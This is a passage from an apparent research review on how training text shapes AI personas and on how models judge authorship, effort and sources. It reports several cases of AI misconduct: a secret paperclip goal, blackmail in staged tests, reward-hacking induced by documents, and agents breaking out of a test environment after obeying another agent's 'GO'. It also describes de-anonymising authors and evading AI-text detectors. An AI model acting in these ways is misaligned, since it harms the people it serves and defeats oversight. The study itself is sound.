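Gwern also argues that nonfiction helps a model predict a wider range of texts than fiction does. A page about the geography of London is useful for predicting guidebooks, news reports and court records. A Harry Potter novel helps mainly with other Harry Potter texts, and the model has to ignore its facts everywhere else. Models do learn this, since they never advise a user who is late for work to travel by the Floo Network, the wizards' system of connected fireplaces. Gwern adds that developers often train on Wikipedia or scientific papers several times because it improves performance, but he can't recall any doing the same with fiction.

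This is convincing for facts but less so for characters. Assistants don't recommend magic from Harry Potter as a way to travel, but Claude Opus 4 did produce a secret goal of making paperclips when researchers started the sentence for it. The difference may be that the Assistant is an AI. If some of what stories about AI contain helps a model predict how an AI would reply, the model can't keep them as separate from its replies as it keeps stories about Hogwarts.

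Gwern also recommends difficult forms. A poem in a strict metre is hard to predict, so a model has more to learn from it. It is also an "informal proof-of-work", evidence that the text is not the disposable output of a cheap model. (In cryptography, a proof of work is a computation that is hard to do and easy to check.) According to the theory of costly signals, this can work only while the form is harder for generators than for serious writers. Gwern allows for this by telling writers to be stranger if a model can be prompted to produce what they just wrote. The required strangeness rises as imitation gets easier, much like the employer's threshold in Spence's model.

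He thinks mass-producing text is risky because later models may recognise the older model that wrote it and associate its publisher with deception and laziness. He concedes that when he wrote the essay, models were biased toward their own writing and web text seemed to have become better training material since ChatGPT, which is evidence against his view. He expects both to change, but calls this part of his argument speculative.

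In the essay, Gwern most values information that the model couldn't have predicted, rather than effort for its own sake. He advises people to write either quickly with little effort or slowly with a lot of effort, and to avoid the middle. He prefers a hurried rant with a new idea to a polished version of a familiar one.

His argument also needs to explain why a model that recognises a text as low-effort would discount it. In the two-author example, a model with perfect truesight still asserts the claim 90% of the time when it continues a careless document. Gwern offers a partial explanation when he suggests that post-training instils a strong persona, which stray text can't easily override. The model would then give low-effort claims less weight if its persona resembles a careful author, but recognising them as low-effort may not help if the persona resembles a character from low-effort stories.

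### Counting stories

The case for volume starts from the fact that a text predictor with nothing else to go on follows the frequencies in its training text. Silverbook, whose slogan in *Hyperstition progress report* is "dilution of pollution is our solution", estimates that friendly stories made up 30% of the fiction about AI in training sets. By his estimate, adding five thousand novels at the planned 100,000 words each would raise that to 53%. An assistant whose character came from a random story about AI would then be slightly more likely to be kind than not.

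The novels don't have to be credible, or even good, to serve as role models. Silverbook admits that the early ones "kinda suck" for human readers and isn't sure that readability matters for his purpose. Repetition can also outweigh credibility. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that models reading conflicting documents preferred institutional sources, but that repeating claims from less credible sources could reverse this preference.

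A model that distinguishes between kinds of text still uses frequencies within each kind, so the argument depends on which kind the novels belong to. The 5,000 novels share a premise and a method of production. A model could learn them as a separate genre, "generated novels with a supportive AI companion", and a thousand more would then mostly improve its predictions of that genre. To change the Assistant, the stories have to affect what the model predicts about AIs in general or the Assistant in particular. Silverbook's next project addresses this more directly, with stories about a newly named benevolent being and a prompt that identifies the trained model as one. According to *Silicon Morality Plays*, he doesn't really expect it to work but thinks it is cheap enough to try.

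Astral Codex Ten describes a dilemma for anyone who writes for AI. If a model takes a weighted average of everything it has read, a single essay will have almost no effect because it is such a small part of the text. If the model can think the question through by itself, it will soon think further than the essay does. The post raises the question of what theory between these two would allow a well-written essay to matter.

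A single careful essay could have some influence on an assistant that follows careful authors. In a collection of 1,000 documents of which 100 are careful, another careful essay would count as one among about a hundred instead of one among about a thousand. But most subjects have far more than a hundred careful documents, and the advantage disappears once a model can do better by reasoning than by following anyone. An essay would matter most on a subject that few careful people have written about and that a model can't yet settle by itself.

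### What post-training leaves

The plan to flood the web came partly from people who doubted it would work. Scott Siskind, who writes Astral Codex Ten, helped write the AI Futures Project's post against the fear of self-fulfilling misalignment. According to the post, if the fear were justified, a million stories about well-behaved AIs would solve the problem. Siskind recalled, "At the time, I thought I was joking," when he later announced a $5,000 grant for Silverbook's novels, in a passage that *Here's an Idea for You* (2025) reproduces.

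AI Futures Project argues that pretraining has only a minority influence on what a model values. If its influence were greater, Claude should resemble the robots of science fiction or the average person on the internet. Instead, Claude mostly behaves like the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be. It also shares its parent company's interest in altruism and animal rights, which most people who write online care less about. The project also expects reinforcement learning on hard problems to produce drives that don't come from stories, such as a determination to succeed at any task. It cites an estimate that this kind of training would grow from 1–10% of computing power to 50% by 2026, though it admits that no formal argument connects a share of computing power to a share of a model's values.

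Its main experimental evidence comes from Anthropic, where researchers trained Claude on invented documents. Some described it as a model that constantly cheats on the scoring of its tasks, and others as one that never does. The first group made it cheat more. But the researchers had added the documents by fine-tuning, which makes them far more prominent than pages scattered through a pretraining set, and even simple post-training aimed at behaviour removed most of the effect. AI Futures Project concludes that such prophecies work only when they are very prominent and little of the later training opposes them. Turner takes the danger more seriously but agrees that individual texts are insignificant. In a disclaimer in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, he tells pessimists to keep sharing their opinions, because self-censorship would make no difference among trillions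 of tokens.

A reader of the project's post replied that a model may still fall back on characters from pretraining when a situation is far enough from anything in post-training. The situations people worry about most, such as a model discovering that it could take control of its own servers, are the hardest to train for, so good behaviour in ordinary conversations is weak evidence of how a model would behave in them. The effect of stories can also survive post-training. Marks and colleagues point out that the differences Tice and colleagues produced in pretraining were still present in the post-trained assistants.

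The dispute continued after Anthropic attributed Claude's blackmail in staged tests to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on survival. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* (2026) objects that other explanations fit equally well. The model might have drawn on the many stories in which humans blackmail each other, in a scenario so contrived that blackmail was the obvious next step. Or reinforcement learning might have given it a weak drive for power. The post also argues that the underlying model is not the persona, and that a superhuman system would discover the usefulness of power without learning it from fiction. One commenter replied that the cause of a behaviour and its best remedy can differ. Stories may have caused the habit, and it may have persisted because the original post-training didn't address it, even if post-training is strong enough to remove it.

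That reply reconciles much of the evidence, but it limits AI Futures Project's argument to values and conduct that developers deliberately train. Developers have less reason to train a model's opinion on what AI will be like in 2040, so pretraining text could remain the main influence on such forecasts even if the project is right about values.

### Results that would tell the views apart

The views differ most clearly on what happens when researchers change one property of the text and keep the others fixed. The entries below extend each argument to cases its proponents did not always discuss.

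| Test | Gwern | Volume view | AI Futures Project | Persona selection model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add many generated stories about kind AIs to pretraining | Little effect, or a backfire | Behaviour improves as their share grows | Little effect after post-training | Behaviour improves if the model links the Assistant to the characters |
| Present a forecast in careful essays or in equally long generated articles | The essays change answers more | Equal effect | No clear prediction for forecasts | The essays change answers more if the Assistant resembles careful authors |
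| Label the text as fiction | The effect shrinks | Little change | Little effect on values either way | Claims lose force, but characters keep much of theirs |
| Use a model that is better at recognising authors | Cheap text has less effect | Little change | Post-training still dominates | Cheap claims may lose force, while role models need not |

A test of the first row has to include situations that post-training didn't cover. Otherwise, a null result could mean only that the developers had trained for those questions. The test should also vary the number of stories. If the volume view is right, adding a thousand more novels should keep helping until friendly characters dominate, but a model that has grouped the novels as one genre should stop changing much earlier.

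The second row is harder to test fairly, because the essays might have a larger effect just by including facts that the generator didn't have. None of the four views predicts that effort will have an effect if it doesn't change the text.

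## Whether models can infer effort, expertise and sincerity from text

Researchers have tested in detail whether models can tell who wrote a text and whether a machine wrote it. There is less evidence on whether models can tell what the author knew, and hardly any on whether they can tell how long the author worked on the text.

### Who is writing

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight facts about each user, including age, income and place of birth. In one example, a commenter complains about getting stuck at a junction "waiting for a hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the person lives in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' label 85.5% of the time. The researchers had labelled users by reading the same comments, with forum names and a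 search engine that the models didn't have, and they dropped labels they were unsure of. The figure therefore measures agreement with careful human readers, who may have been wrong about some users. When the researchers ran the comments through a commercial tool that deletes details such as places, dates and organisations, GPT-4's guess still matched the location label about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

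Newer models can often name the person who wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Nobody had published the reviews or disclosed who wrote each one, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. For each guess, a model saw a single review and had no search tool or list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55.5% of the time, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 37.7% and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.4%. A random pick from the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers would be right less than once in 3,000 tries.

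Models identify authors partly by knowing who works on what. Reviewers like to cite their own papers, and in a separate set of recent public reviews, Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who did but only 17% of the rest. A detector classed about half of the reviews in the second group as machine-written, and such reviews can almost never be traced to their authors. Desai and colleagues tried to measure how much topic alone helps with research papers. When they gave Claude Opus 5.5 five keywords and asked which researchers work on that problem, it named a co-author for 12% of 34 papers. It named one for 53% when given the title and abstract, and for 76% when given the full text.

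Wording also helps models identify writers, at least for reviews. After a model rewrote a set of private reviews to disguise their style, the success rate of Opus 5.5 and Argon fell from about 41% to 15%. The same rewriting made little difference for stories. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised her in unpublished drafts, some in genres she had never published in, which topic alone can't easily explain. Length helps as well. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

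The best predictor of whether a model can identify an author, however, is how much of that author's writing it was probably trained on. Fable 5.2 named the user behind 69% of Reddit comments by people with more than 500 posts in the same forum in the past year, but only 2% of comments by people with none. Among the ICML reviewers, it identified none of the reviews by people it described as unfamiliar and 76% of those by people it described as very familiar.

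A model may recognise the essayist who spent a year on the future of AI, even from an unsigned text, if she has been publishing for two decades. It could then draw on information about her expertise and record. Her care won't help the model identify her if the essay is her first publication. Recognition also makes forgery easier. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write two comments in the style of each of several hundred Reddit users, given only the username and the forum. The model later attributed at least one of its two imitations to the real person for 45% of the users it knew well and could identify from real comments.

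### Whether a machine wrote it

Early tests of whether models recognise their own writing gave conflicting results. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Panickssery and others found in 2024 that models had some ability to do so, and that models that were better at it tended to prefer their own text. Davidson and others used different prompts and found no consistent ability. The models they tested picked the answer that seemed best.

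Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) found the same problem on a larger scale in *Know Thyself?*. They had ten models write 100 texts each, then asked every model which of the ten had written each text. The models were right 10 to 11% of the time, about the 10% expected from guessing. With 500-word texts, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. In their reasoning, the models often associated good writing with these names, so they were partly judging quality instead of origin. Models asked to judge effort could easily judge quality instead, too.

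A year later, the best models are very good at the related task of telling whether a human or an AI wrote a document's prose and, separately, which of the two came up with its ideas, meaning its claims, events and organisation. Desai and colleagues tested 72 models released since mid-2024 on both questions. GPT-4o, from 2024, got both right for 27% of documents, and Fable 5.2 did so for 91%. The table compares Fable 5.2 with two specialised detectors, Pangram for prose and IdeaLens for ideas, on a sample of 860 documents.

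| Prose by / ideas by | Prose: Fable 5.2 | Prose: Pangram | Ideas: Fable 5.2 | Ideas: IdeaLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human / human | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Human / AI | 100% | 96% | 98% | 68% |
| AI / AI | 96.5% | 96.5% | 89.2% | 83.8% |
| AI / human | 81.2% | not scored | 99.3% | 93.4% |

The last row includes human documents that a model had only lightly polished, which explains some of the errors on prose. The researchers, one of whom works for the company that makes Pangram, left Pangram out of that row because it uses a different definition of AI editing. In a larger test, Pangram flagged none of 9,687 human documents as machine-written and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one.

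Some models may have trained on the datasets, which were public, but accuracy was at most 3.4% lower on 200 stories from after the models' training cutoffs. Dates in the text didn't explain the accuracy either, since changing every year to 2026 in 190 documents altered at most four of the leading models' verdicts on either question.

Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon could also name the company behind about 98% or more of the texts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. For texts by eight other developers' models, the best of the three named the right company 35% of the time. They could almost never name the exact model if it was new. Fable 5.2 correctly identified the model for one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, which is no better than what Bai and colleagues found.

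People who have read a lot of AI writing can identify it as well as detection software can. The Argument's *The literary world is sleepwalking into an AI disaster* cites a study in which Pangram and a panel of such readers both identified AI text almost perfectly. Literary judges may not have that experience. The 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize gave regional awards to three stories that Pangram classed as wholly or substantially machine-written. Claude also classed a winning story this way when asked, but according to Desai and colleagues, the accused author was cleared of misconduct and went on to win the overall prize. Outside an experiment, there is often no record that could settle such a case.

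A model's internal activity also differs between human and machine text. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) compared model-written summaries of news articles with human summaries of the same articles, which kept topic and length similar. A linear classifier given only the model's internal activity could tell the two apart, even for very short texts. The activity therefore contains this information in an accessible form, though the model may not use it.

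None of this measures effort, because the label "human" covers both an essay that took a year to write and a comment typed in ten seconds.

### How much of the text is the author's

The degree of AI assistance is harder to detect than full generation. It might seem a closer measure of effort, because a person who rewrites most of a draft has presumably done more than one who accepts it. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compares 14 stylistic features across 45,000 human and generated texts and 273,420 AI-edited ones. Generated text differed from human text in consistent ways, but AI editing didn't move human text partway toward generated text. A detector therefore can't estimate the amount of editing from where a text falls between the two. *MixDetect* (2026) tries to locate the edits word by word instead of giving the whole text one label.

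*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) had people edit AI-written abstracts. The more characters they changed, the more likely the detector Pangram was to stop classifying the abstract as AI-generated. This happened for only about a fifth of the abstracts, and the number of characters changed is a poor measure of how much thought went into the edits.

Another approach uses both the prompt and the finished text to estimate how much a person contributed. It assumes that if the person's prompt makes the text easy to predict, the person supplied most of its content. The score is 1 − *I*(text | prompt) / *I*(text), where *I* is the text's total surprisal, the sum of −log *p* over all tokens, and *p* is the probability the model assigns to each token. If a text has a surprisal of 100 without the prompt and 40 with it, the estimated human contribution is 0.6.

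Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, show how easily this fails. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to write news articles from their titles, then repeated the request, telling it to include eight meaningless codes such as PX-7A9-A11. The average score rose from 0.55 to 0.75. A random code is almost impossible to predict without the prompt and almost certain with it, so copying one scores close to the maximum. In another test, they added the codes to finished articles and scored the same text twice. The text scored 0.17 when the scoring model's prompt left out the codes and 0.68 when it included them.

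Amin and colleagues also prove a limit that a better score cannot remove. A person may have typed the prompt or pasted it from another chatbot, and the record looks the same in both cases. If the person's contribution could be either 0 or *c*, the safest estimate is *c*/2, which is off by *c*/2 either way. Only evidence about how the text was written can reduce that error. Models usually have even less evidence during training, because web pages seldom include any prompts used to write them.

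### Expertise and sincerity

In the Reddit study, the attributes closest to expertise were among the hardest to infer. GPT-4 matched the label for education 67.8% of the time and for occupation 71.6%, compared with 97.8% for sex. A commenter's physics degree is also weak evidence that she understands the nutrition study she is discussing.

The cover letters on Freelancer.com offer a more direct comparison. Before ChatGPT, the scores that Galdin and Silbert's language model gave the letters correlated at 0.55 with applicants' ability. An applicant's visible record, including reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability, so the scores contained information about ability that the profile didn't. But Galdin and Silbert inferred ability from an economic model of how people bid and how long they spent applying, rather than testing it directly, and that model assumes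 that abler applicants find good letters easier to write.

Sincerity is harder to test because the experimenter needs to know what the author believed. Conference records show who wrote each review, but not whether the reviewer meant it. An experimenter could ask informed people to each write one essay for a view they hold and one for a view they reject, with the same pay, time and length. The model would then have to identify the sincere essay in each pair. The studies of author identification and machine authorship don't test this. Detecting machine text, for example, doesn't distinguish a ghostwriter from a believer, since both are human. Joshi and colleagues could tell from a small network's internal activity whether it was about to answer truthfully, but they studied the network's own answers, not its judgment of whether an author was honest.

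In some cases, a model can't infer sincerity from the text alone. A virologist who endorses a product she thinks is useless might write the same two sentences as a colleague who admires it. A model would need outside information to tell them apart, such as who paid for the endorsement, and it is more likely to have that information if it can identify the author.

Surface signs that a person wrote a text are also easy to fake. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) describes how writers can delete the phrases people associate with chatbots, tell the chatbot to avoid them, or use a tool to add typing errors. A model that treated typing errors as a sign of sincerity would be misled by text whose errors came from such a tool.

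### Hours and drafts

No published experiment appears to have given a model finished pieces of prose, asked how many hours or drafts each had taken, and checked the answers against records. *ScholaWrite* (2025) contains such records. It logged researchers' keystrokes as they wrote papers, so its data show how long they spent producing and revising text. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (2026) explains that writers pause while they plan, type in bursts of about a clause, and delete and retype as they revise, while copying a finished text mostly involves perception and finger movement. The finished text doesn't show these patterns, so two people could submit the same paragraph, one after an hour of rewriting and the other after a minute of copying.

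The Freelancer.com data come closest to a direct test of whether models can infer effort, because they link the time spent on a letter to a language model's score for it. But the model was scoring how well the letter fitted the job, and it wasn't asked to estimate the time spent.

Researchers have used language models to estimate how long software tasks would take a person. Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* used Claude to estimate this for tasks that Claude had handled, and checked the method on programming tasks with known times. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) compared a model's estimates with 34 human ones. The model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the human estimates, and the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.83. Anthropic had reported correlations of 0.46 to 0.48 for an earlier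 Claude model on a different set of tasks. METR's sample is small, and its human estimates were themselves guesses.

These estimates concern how long a task would take a person, not how long a particular author spent. An expert who finishes in an hour and a beginner who needs a week would get the same figure for the same result. This is a serious defect for someone who wants to reward hard work, but less of one for Spence's purposes, because a model that could judge how long a novice would need to produce an essay would be estimating the effort needed to fake it. That estimate would also have to account for the novice's access to a chatbot.

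Carelessness may be easier to spot than care, but small open models were poor at spotting it without training. *LazyReview* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected passages from peer reviews that dismiss a paper on superficial grounds, for example by calling its results unsurprising without saying why. Training the models on labelled examples raised their accuracy at classifying these passages by 10 to 20 points. Human annotators also often disagreed about the labels. Even with improved guidelines and examples, a new group reached an agreement score of only 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the passages were a single sentence, and a reviewer who spent two days on a paper can still write a lazy sentence, so a passage labelled lazy doesn't show that the reviewer put in little effort.

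### Effort that goes into choosing

Machine-written text can also take a lot of work. In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, Gwern estimates how many bits of information his choices added to one AI-generated illustration for his website. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. He counts fewer than 20 bits for the prompt, fewer than 20 for five to ten rounds of picking the best of four images, and up to 13 for a style profile based on 9,000 earlier ratings. With a few smaller items, the total is below 65, compared with fewer than 10 for a blogger who types three words and takes the first result. He guesses that his image contains about six times as much information and took perhaps a hundred times as much work.

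The same arithmetic applies to an editor who generates 1,024 stories and keeps the best. That choice adds at most ten bits of information, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, but reading all the stories at ten minutes each would take about 170 hours. The chosen story may be much better than the average draft, but someone who sees only that story can't tell whether it was the best of 1,024 or a lucky first attempt. A detector would correctly classify it as machine-written in either case.

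Text can also contain information that took no effort to add. The random tropes in Silverbook's novels made the novels less predictable, but adding them required no thought about any particular novel. Like the random codes in the news articles, the tropes would raise a score that treats unpredictability as human contribution.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to effort in machine-drafted text. *Signaling in the Age of AI* measured how long freelancers spent editing letters that the site's AI tool had drafted. Most sent the draft with little or no change. When the same person edited for one standard deviation longer, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, an increase equal to about two thirds of the average rate for such letters. People may edit more carefully when a job suits them, so the editing didn't necessarily cause the offers. By contrast, Galdin and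 Silbert's language model gave lower scores to AI-drafted letters that had taken longer. Perhaps the editing improved something that employers noticed and the scoring model didn't, though the two studies used different samples and measures.

### Being able to tell and making use of it

In nearly all of these experiments, someone asked the model about the author. A model that reads an essay to answer a question about AI policy gets no such prompt, and even a direct request doesn't always reveal what the model can do. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) found that Claude could name him from two new paragraphs on a subject he had hardly ever written about, even though it firmly believed it couldn't. A commenter on *Claude doesn't know who you are* spent four turns persuading Claude Opus 4.8 to guess, and it guessed wrong. The older Opus 4.7 treated the same request as a fun puzzle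 and got it right.

The setting in which a model is used matters as much as the model itself. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when Desai and colleagues used it through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but for only 14 when they queried it directly. More reasoning also helps. For users about whom Fable 5.2 had little knowledge, its success rate rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest. A model that skims twenty search results is unlikely to reason that much about the author of each.

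Post-trained models register whether they wrote a text, even when they aren't asked about its author. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how widely a model spreads its predictions for the next word. The spread was three to four times smaller when post-trained models continued their own replies than when they read text from elsewhere. Llama 3.1 70B's predictions were also less spread out after its own answers than after other models' answers to the same questions. The version without post-training showed no such difference, so learning to predict text doesn't explain the effect by itself.

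This recognition changes the model's confidence in the next word, which is different from trusting the text's claims. It is also separate from what the model can report. When Asvin G. and Lindsey asked models whether someone else had written part of their reply, the models often answered correctly, but they used a different internal mechanism, which became active only just before they answered. If judgements about other authors work the same way, a model could summarise the year-long essay without ever judging who wrote it or how carefully.

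## How models weigh sources they read in a prompt

A chatbot that searches the web often finds pages that disagree, some of them advertising or propaganda. Researchers imitate this by putting conflicting or self-interested texts in a prompt and asking a question about them. They change one thing about a text, such as its style, the source named above it, how many times it appears or what its author stands to gain, and check whether the model's answer changes.

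None of these experiments varied how much work an author had put into a text. Of the features they did vary, only the number of copies and the author's gain bear on the theory of costly signals, because an extra copy takes the sender almost no effort and a commission gives the sender a reason to mislead. A newspaper may spend decades earning its reputation, but the researchers just typed in its name, and a chatbot can produce a scholarly tone in seconds. A model that responds to a newspaper's name or a scholarly tone has learned what reliable text tends to look like, which a forger can also learn.

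### References, tone and relevance

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) ran an early test of how a text's style and relevance affect whether a model adopts its answer. They used GPT-4 to write contested questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. For 238 of these, they collected 2,208 paragraphs from real web pages, some answering yes and some no. A model read one paragraph from each side, in both orders, and had to answer using only those texts. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model gave that paragraph's answer.

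The researchers then had another model edit the paragraphs in ways that make people trust a text more. Some edits added scientific references or further information, and others made the tone more objective or the language more technical. Compared with a control edit that added "Thanks for reading!" at the end, these changes made no difference or lowered the win rate. Relevance mattered much more. Adding an opening line that said the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. The unedited paragraphs most similar to the question also tended to win with every model except GPT-4.

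Wan and colleagues conclude that models largely ignore features that people find important. Ignoring the references was reasonable in one respect, because a chatbot had added them in seconds and they weren't evidence of research. But this doesn't explain why the models ignored them, since the opening line was just as easy to add and did influence the models. The study used models from 2023 and didn't show them web addresses, so they couldn't use anything they had learned about the sites.

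### Machine-written style

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, found that language models favored machine-written prose over human prose, which suggests that they don't discount low-effort text by default. They took descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and summaries of 250 films, all written by people, and had language models write their own versions. The same or other models then read both versions of an item and chose which product, paper or film to recommend. The prompts didn't reveal who had written what.

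Models chose the version written by GPT-4 89% of the time for products, 78% for papers and 70% for films. Human judges chose it 36%, 61% and 58% of the time. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 13 human judges, six for each kind of text, but for products people and models favoured different versions.

Five models that served as both writers and judges seem to favour machine-written prose in general, not just their own. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested this with the same data. On average, the models chose their own product descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time, and other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of text, the extra preference for their own was 1.9 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The test would very probably have detected a preference of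 five points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the calculations use public counts that anyone can check.

But choosing a product is different from believing a claim. Żatuchin cites work by Chen and others in which models preferred their own text when the prompt concerned style, but not when they answered factual questions from retrieved passages. The five models also date from 2024 or earlier, when models were poor at recognising who had written a text. The leading models of 2026 can reliably identify machine prose, and they might penalise it or still favour it.

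### Named sources

Models respond strongly to the name on a text. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlets' names, and asked which story had the higher journalistic standards. It did the same with research papers and journals. The larger models had strong and mostly similar preferences, while the smallest had weak ones.

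Some of these preferences reflect expertise. Models chose papers labelled with the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time on health, but only 19% on computer vision. Other preferences are harder to defend. Some models preferred outlets with fewer followers, and models often treated a source described as "established in" a given year differently from one described by the equivalent age in years. Models could also fail to recognise the same source under a different label. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its name but only 53% under its handle on X.

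Khan and colleagues also used real coverage of 3,855 events, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The models' choices shifted noticeably when the outlets' names were swapped on the unchanged articles. Telling the models not to favour any source barely helped, and sometimes strengthened their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. The same careful essay about AI would presumably do better under a famous newspaper's name than on its author's own website.

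Schuster and colleagues invented sources so that the reputations of real outlets wouldn't affect the results. They gave thirteen open models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, place or event, for example about someone's date of birth, and measured how much adding source names changed the probability of each answer. All the models favoured a table with a named source over one without. Most ranked government agencies above newspapers, and both above private individuals and social media users. Models also favoured sources with larger circulations or follower counts, but an academic title made little difference. A scholar writing under her own name would therefore get more weight than an anonymous page but less than an unfamiliar government agency.

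Asking a model which source it trusts doesn't reliably show which one it will favour. In 38 of 195 comparisons by Schuster and colleagues, models named one source as more credible when asked directly, but favoured the other when answering questions about the tables. Wan and colleagues found that models' ratings of how convincing a paragraph was had little to do with its win rate. Khan and colleagues found that models often ranked outlets differently when choosing between stories than when asked about the outlets themselves.

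### The same claim twice

The ranking of sources turned out to be fragile. Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government agency against social media users in three arrangements:

| What the model read against the agency's table | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One user's table, printed twice | 30.0 |
| The same table printed twice, under two different users' names | 33.9 |
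| One table, with both users' names above it | 6.2 |

A second copy of a table from the same user adds no evidence, just as the second of a thousand texts from one generator adds none. Agreement between two independent users is new evidence, but it should count the same whether it is shown in one table or two. But printing the table again moved the models by 30 points, and attributing the second copy to another person added only about four more. In both cases, every model now favoured the social media claim over the agency's.

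Repetition also worked for tables with no source, and it had even more effect when neither side named one. This suggests that source names partly protected the models from repetition. Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

Training helped more. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by 79% when a government agency competed with an unnamed source, and kept 72.5% of the model's original preference for the agency. The training examples included only newspapers and private individuals, so the model had learned something more general than a rule about those sources.

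This is the closest prompt-based test of mass-produced text, and the models favoured repeated claims, but the test was narrow. The copies were identical, so a search tool could detect and remove them, whereas a generator can word the same claim in many different ways. The models also had to answer immediately, without reasoning, and because the facts were invented, they had no prior knowledge to judge them by. Models can't check forecasts about AI in 2040 either, but they have been trained on many arguments about them.

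### Speakers with something to gain

Psychologists use the term epistemic vigilance for adjusting trust in a message to the competence and motives of its source. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied vigilance about motives. In one experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated how many more blue dots than yellow ones a blurred picture contained. They then saw another player's number, which that player had either offered as advice or written down without knowing anyone was looking. Both models moved their estimates further towards the number when it was seen in secret than when it was offered as advice, as people do. They also moved them further when the players shared a reward than when they competed for it.

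The next experiment compared models with a mathematical account of how a rational listener treats advice. In this account, a speaker values an outcome at λ*R*_L + (1 − λ)*R*_S, where *R*_L is what the listener gets, *R*_S is what the speaker gets, and λ runs from 0 for a selfish speaker to 1 for a selfless one. Suppose a client gains 10 from a good fund and loses 5 on a bad one, while the adviser earns a commission of 6 on either. If λ is 0.8, recommending the good fund is worth 9.2 to the adviser and recommending the bad one −2.8, so a recommendation is good evidence that the fund is good. If λ is 0.2, the values are 6.8 and 3.8, so the adviser has reason to recommend both funds and the client learns much less from a recommendation.

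Wu and colleagues described four speakers of varying closeness to the listener, each with four possible rewards for making a recommendation, in scenarios about finance, property and medicine. They asked each model how much it trusted the speaker, how attractive the reward was and how good the recommended option was likely to be. They then calculated what a rational listener with the same views on trust and reward would have concluded. The correlation between this and the model's answers was 0.79 to 0.91 for four leading models of the time, about 0.7 for the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. A model can have a high correlation if it applies its view of the speaker consistently, even if that view is wrong.

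The researchers then used 300 real sponsorship segments from YouTube videos, with the product names removed. The correlations almost disappeared. The ranges in the table cover four ways of wording the prompt.

| Model | Invented scenarios (average) | YouTube sponsorships | Sponsorships, with a reminder to consider motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | −0.01 to 0.12 | 0.14 to 0.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.03 to 0.19 | 0.20 to 0.28 |
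| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | −0.01 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.15 |

Some of this drop is reasonable, because a real sponsorship segment contains product details that a sensible listener would use but the mathematical account leaves out. Still, adding a one-sentence reminder about the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlation for every model and wording, so the models had been making less use of motives than they could. The fit was generally worse for long transcripts than for short ones. This matters for text about AI, because a 30,000-word essay or a company's white paper seldom begins by stating what its author would gain if readers believed it.

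*Beyond Skepticism* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.958 between models' judgements and human judgements when the prompt tells models to consider a teacher's motives. That figure deserves little weight because the study reuses the earlier tasks on models of the same generation and cites work on unrelated subjects, such as network connectivity, to support parts of its method.

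### Agents that follow bad advice

Newer models still follow self-interested advice when they act on a user's behalf. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment. One had reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm, but when another agent posted "GO" on a shared message board and set a six-minute deadline, it treated the word as authorisation and ran the code. The message took the other agent little effort to write, and that agent had no authority to give permission.

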